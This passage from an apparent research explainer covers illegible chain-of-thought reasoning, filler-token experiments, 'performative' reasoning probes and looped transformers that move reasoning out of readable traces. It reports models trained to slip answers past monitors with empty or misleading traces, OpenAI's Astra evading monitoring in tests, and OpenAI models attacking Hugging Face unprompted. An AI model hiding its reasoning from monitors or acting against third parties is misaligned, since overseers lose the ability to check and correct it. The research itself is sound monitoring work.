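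The same fault could look like language mixing, because a model's vocabulary contains tokens from many languages. Another line of the same R1 trace contains "PHÂN", a Vietnamese syllable, for no apparent reason. Words from real language mixing, such as QwQ's "undefined", usually fit their sentences, but a better check is to run the same prompts on a second host and compare the answers as well as the traces.

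In its illegible passages, o3 keeps returning to the same few words, such as "marinade" and "vantage". Server faults don't explain this, because random errors would produce words from across the vocabulary.

### What Jose conceded

Jose found the replication "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad servers had contaminated the results, so the paper doesn't support some of its claims. He wrote that he should have tested each host's accuracy instead of trusting its label. Others had also told him that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow.

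He still defends the experiment in which he cut traces off, which he thinks shows that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. He also thinks his results for Qwen models depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of that. In another experiment, he drew 100 traces for each of 100 questions and found little overall correlation between legibility and correct answers, but on many individual questions the more legible traces did either better or worse than the less legible ones.

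His main point is that illegible text could help a model and still be worse than clear text, and nostalgebraist agrees. The comparison of hosts shows that R1 did better with legible traces than with illegible ones, but not that it would have done as well by stopping when the illegible text began. nostalgebraist suspects that it would have, but didn't test this.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes a separate attempt to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models, which also ran into difficulty. It discusses the limits of using a language model as the judge. In the Novita run, for example, GPT-4o gave one trace a score of 5, the highest in that run, partly because its chemical notation might confuse readers who don't know it, though a chemist would have had less trouble.

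In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) propose judging a trace's legibility by whether weaker models can use it, instead of by a grader's score. By that standard, dense notation is legible if it helps the weaker model, and a jumble of tokens presumably isn't.

### What each test can show

Because every token gives the model another pass through its layers, a passage can help through its content or just through the extra computation. On some problems, a model needs the tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on yes-or-no problems of increasing size. Accuracy quickly fell to chance with reasoning switched off but was nearly perfect with it on, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size.

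Researchers can edit a passage in four main ways to find out what it contributes.

| Edit | What the model loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the passage | Content, wording and computing steps | Nothing |
| Paraphrase it | The exact wording | The meaning, and roughly the length |
| Translate it | The language | The meaning |
| Replace it with filler | The content | The number of tokens |

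Deleting an illegible passage can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of the computation done while generating it. Jose cut the trace off, which also removed any clear reasoning that would have followed and often the sentence that states the answer. Accuracy was therefore likely to fall somewhat even if the illegible words did nothing.

Paraphrasing a trace tests whether it hides information in its exact wording. If accuracy doesn't fall, the ordinary meaning was probably enough. But the paraphrasing model has to understand the passage, and nobody can faithfully paraphrase "disclaim disclaim illusions", so a fall in accuracy might only mean that the paraphrase was bad. Stable accuracy isn't conclusive either, since earlier experiments found that paraphrasing doesn't always stop models from passing hidden information to one another.

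**Translation** has the same weakness when applied to gibberish, but it is well suited to language mixing. A researcher could replace "undefined" in a Chinese trace with 未定义, let the model continue, and repeat this for many switches. If accuracy stayed the same, the model needed the idea but not the English word. The replaced words should come before the final answer, because a model can copy an answer in any language. Like constrained decoding, translation may force the model to continue from a word to which it assigns low probability.

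Replacing illegible passages with filler is the best way to separate the effect of their content from the effect of the extra computation their tokens allow. Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right with its full traces, 45% when filler replaces the illegible passages, and 30% when those passages are deleted. Half of the 30-point loss from deletion would then come from losing the content and half from losing the tokens.

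*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) shows that deleting a passage can be a misleading test of whether its content is useful. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B to answer two maths problems in one response and rewarded it for the second answer. A monitor reduced the reward if the reasoning about the first problem contained anything useful for the second. The model learned to write an empty first trace and got 96.5% of the second answers right. Deleting that trace lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy completely, so the drop came from having nothing there rather than from losing hidden help.

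Filler can also mislead researchers. When the same team gave Qwen3.5-397B lists of animals or fruits as filler, its accuracy on multiplication fell from about 90% to nearly zero because it wrote long responses instead of using the short answer format. If those lists had replaced part of a trace, the missing passage would have looked essential.

### Computing with meaningless tokens

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues found that meaningless filler tokens could improve a model's performance, but only if the model had been trained with such tokens and only on tasks that split into parallel parts. Checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to ten is one such task, because the model can check different triples at different token positions at the same time.

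Filler tokens don't increase the number of steps a model can compute in sequence. Because the tokens are fixed in advance, the model can't record a result in one token and use it to compute the next. Information can still pass between positions, but only from lower layers to higher ones, and the number of layers stays the same. An ordinary trace doesn't have this limit, because each token the model writes can depend on all the computation before it.

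Newer models can benefit from filler without special training. Baherwani and colleagues told 13 of them to answer immediately, without reasoning, and compared the results with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 inserted before the answer. The prompts included ten worked examples in the same format. These are the accuracies of four models on sums with five to seven nested operations and on products of two four-digit numbers.

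| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The numbers are the same for every problem, so they can't contain information about the answer. With 1,000 problems per test, gains of ten points are far too large to be chance. The biggest gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is less reliable because that model had to write the filler itself, and the margin of error implies that only about 80 of its responses counted.

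It's less clear what the models do with the filler. In Qwen3-235B, animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers on a task that involved counting variables in code. Copying the early layers' hidden states from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered more than 90% of the difference. A probe also read the correct answer better from the hidden states at the filler positions than it did without filler, as it should if the model computes there. But in one multiplication test, filler helped even when the researchers prevented those positions from using the question, so it must have helped there in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spreads its attention.

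Baherwani and colleagues also looked for hidden work on a second task. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but answer "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised its success on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% without reducing its accuracy on even products. This second task is very easy, because a product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit. Filler made no significant difference with two harder conditions.

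So jumbled tokens or a repeated word like "marinade" could in principle help a model, even if the words meant nothing. But filler helps much less than real reasoning, and the team didn't test filler made of text from real reasoning traces, which would be needed to judge illegible passages.

Reinforcement learning didn't teach Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler. When the model could choose its own filler for multiplication problems, it settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits within about 30 training steps, but the benefit was marginal. Training can therefore lead a model to consistently use words that barely help, which is a good reason not to assume that the words o3 uses most are useful.

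Developers can also build a private language deliberately. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes training a model to use abstract tokens that aren't words in any human language as its reasoning trace. Those tokens carry information, but a designed code is quite different from English words turning up in odd places.

### Readable text that does little

Readable passages don't necessarily help the model reach its answer either. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace. They trained a probe on the model's hidden states, interrupted the model and made it answer at once, and used a monitor, a separate model that read only the text and could decline to guess.

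On MMLU-Redux, a set of fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the first two methods could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from near the start. The monitor could do so only much later, because the models kept writing as if they were still deciding. The team calls this "performative" reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, the harder set that Jose's questions came from, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

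The team measured this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's rose during a trace. A difference near zero means that accuracy rose about as fast from reading the text as from reading the hidden states. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on easy questions and 0.012 on hard ones. It fell less for GPT-OSS, from 0.435 to 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning on hard questions may have been performative too.

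Stopping a model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Most of the text on the easy questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer, although it was legible.

Phrases that signal a change of mind were more informative. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also recorded a large shift between answers. The results were inconsistent on whether the phrase and the shift occurred at the same time.

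Training can break even that link. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for right answers that a weaker model couldn't work out from its trace. Qwen learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and continue with false reasoning to a wrong conclusion. It then used the cue word to locate the correct answer in its trace. A reader would have understood every sentence of the trace but misjudged which ones mattered to the model's final answer.

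Probes like Boppana and colleagues' could test illegible and mixed-language passages without editing them. If the probe's confidence in the right answer rises more during a passage of gibberish than over an equal length of filler, the passage probably contributes to the answer. If it stays flat until the English resumes, the gibberish is probably noise. The same comparison would work for the text before and after a switch from Chinese to English.

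### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

A model could also do more of its reasoning without writing anything. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model, recurrent depth (also called a looped transformer), would make less of the model's thinking visible. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) says that OpenAI used the technique in part of the model. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

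In an ordinary model, a hidden state passes through each layer once before the model writes a token. In a looped model, it passes through some of the layers several times:

depth per token = a + R × b

Here b is the number of layers in the loop, R is the number of times the model runs them, and a is the number of other layers. A model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times has a depth of 40 + 3 × 20 = 100. If every step of a calculation took one layer and depended on the step before, 1,000 steps would need at least 17 tokens at a depth of 60 and 10 at a depth of 100. The looped model could write fewer intermediate results, but would still need to write some.

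Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Astra would then still have to write down much of its reasoning. On 9 September, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) questioned in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* whether looping has anything to do with hiding a trace. Every language model computes in hidden states between one token and the next, so a modest amount of looping only adds more of this computation.

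Much heavier looping is possible, at least in small models. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a model with 7 million parameters that solves 97.9% of a set of very hard sudokus and keeps improving beyond 20,000 steps. The paper also reports that looped models can reach a correct deduction and later overwrite it. A written trace might show such a reversal as "wait" followed by a new attempt, but a loop would leave no text for a reader to check.

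Many of the researchers who objected to Astra's design worried about this sort of growth. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, didn't know whether Astra itself was much harder to monitor, but feared that OpenAI could later increase the looping massively. Others expected competing developers to copy the design.

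Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

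OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more without a trace when their pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes add to this effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the same relationship. Ordinary progress in pretraining would therefore move some reasoning out of the trace even if no developer used loops, so looping may not be the main cause.

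The November study also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its trace, whereas OpenAI found in March that control fell with more reinforcement learning. If control keeps improving, the language of a trace will depend more on what a model's instructions and training encourage, so it will be weaker evidence of a bias in the middle layers.

For now, traces reveal a lot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says reading them could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading their traces was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

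In a looped model, steps missing from the trace are harder to interpret than written ones, because the model may have carried them out inside the loop. Written words still feed into everything that follows, and a long calculation still needs some of them. Language switches could also become rarer just because the model writes fewer tokens, so a trace entirely in English wouldn't show that the model's hidden states had become any more English.
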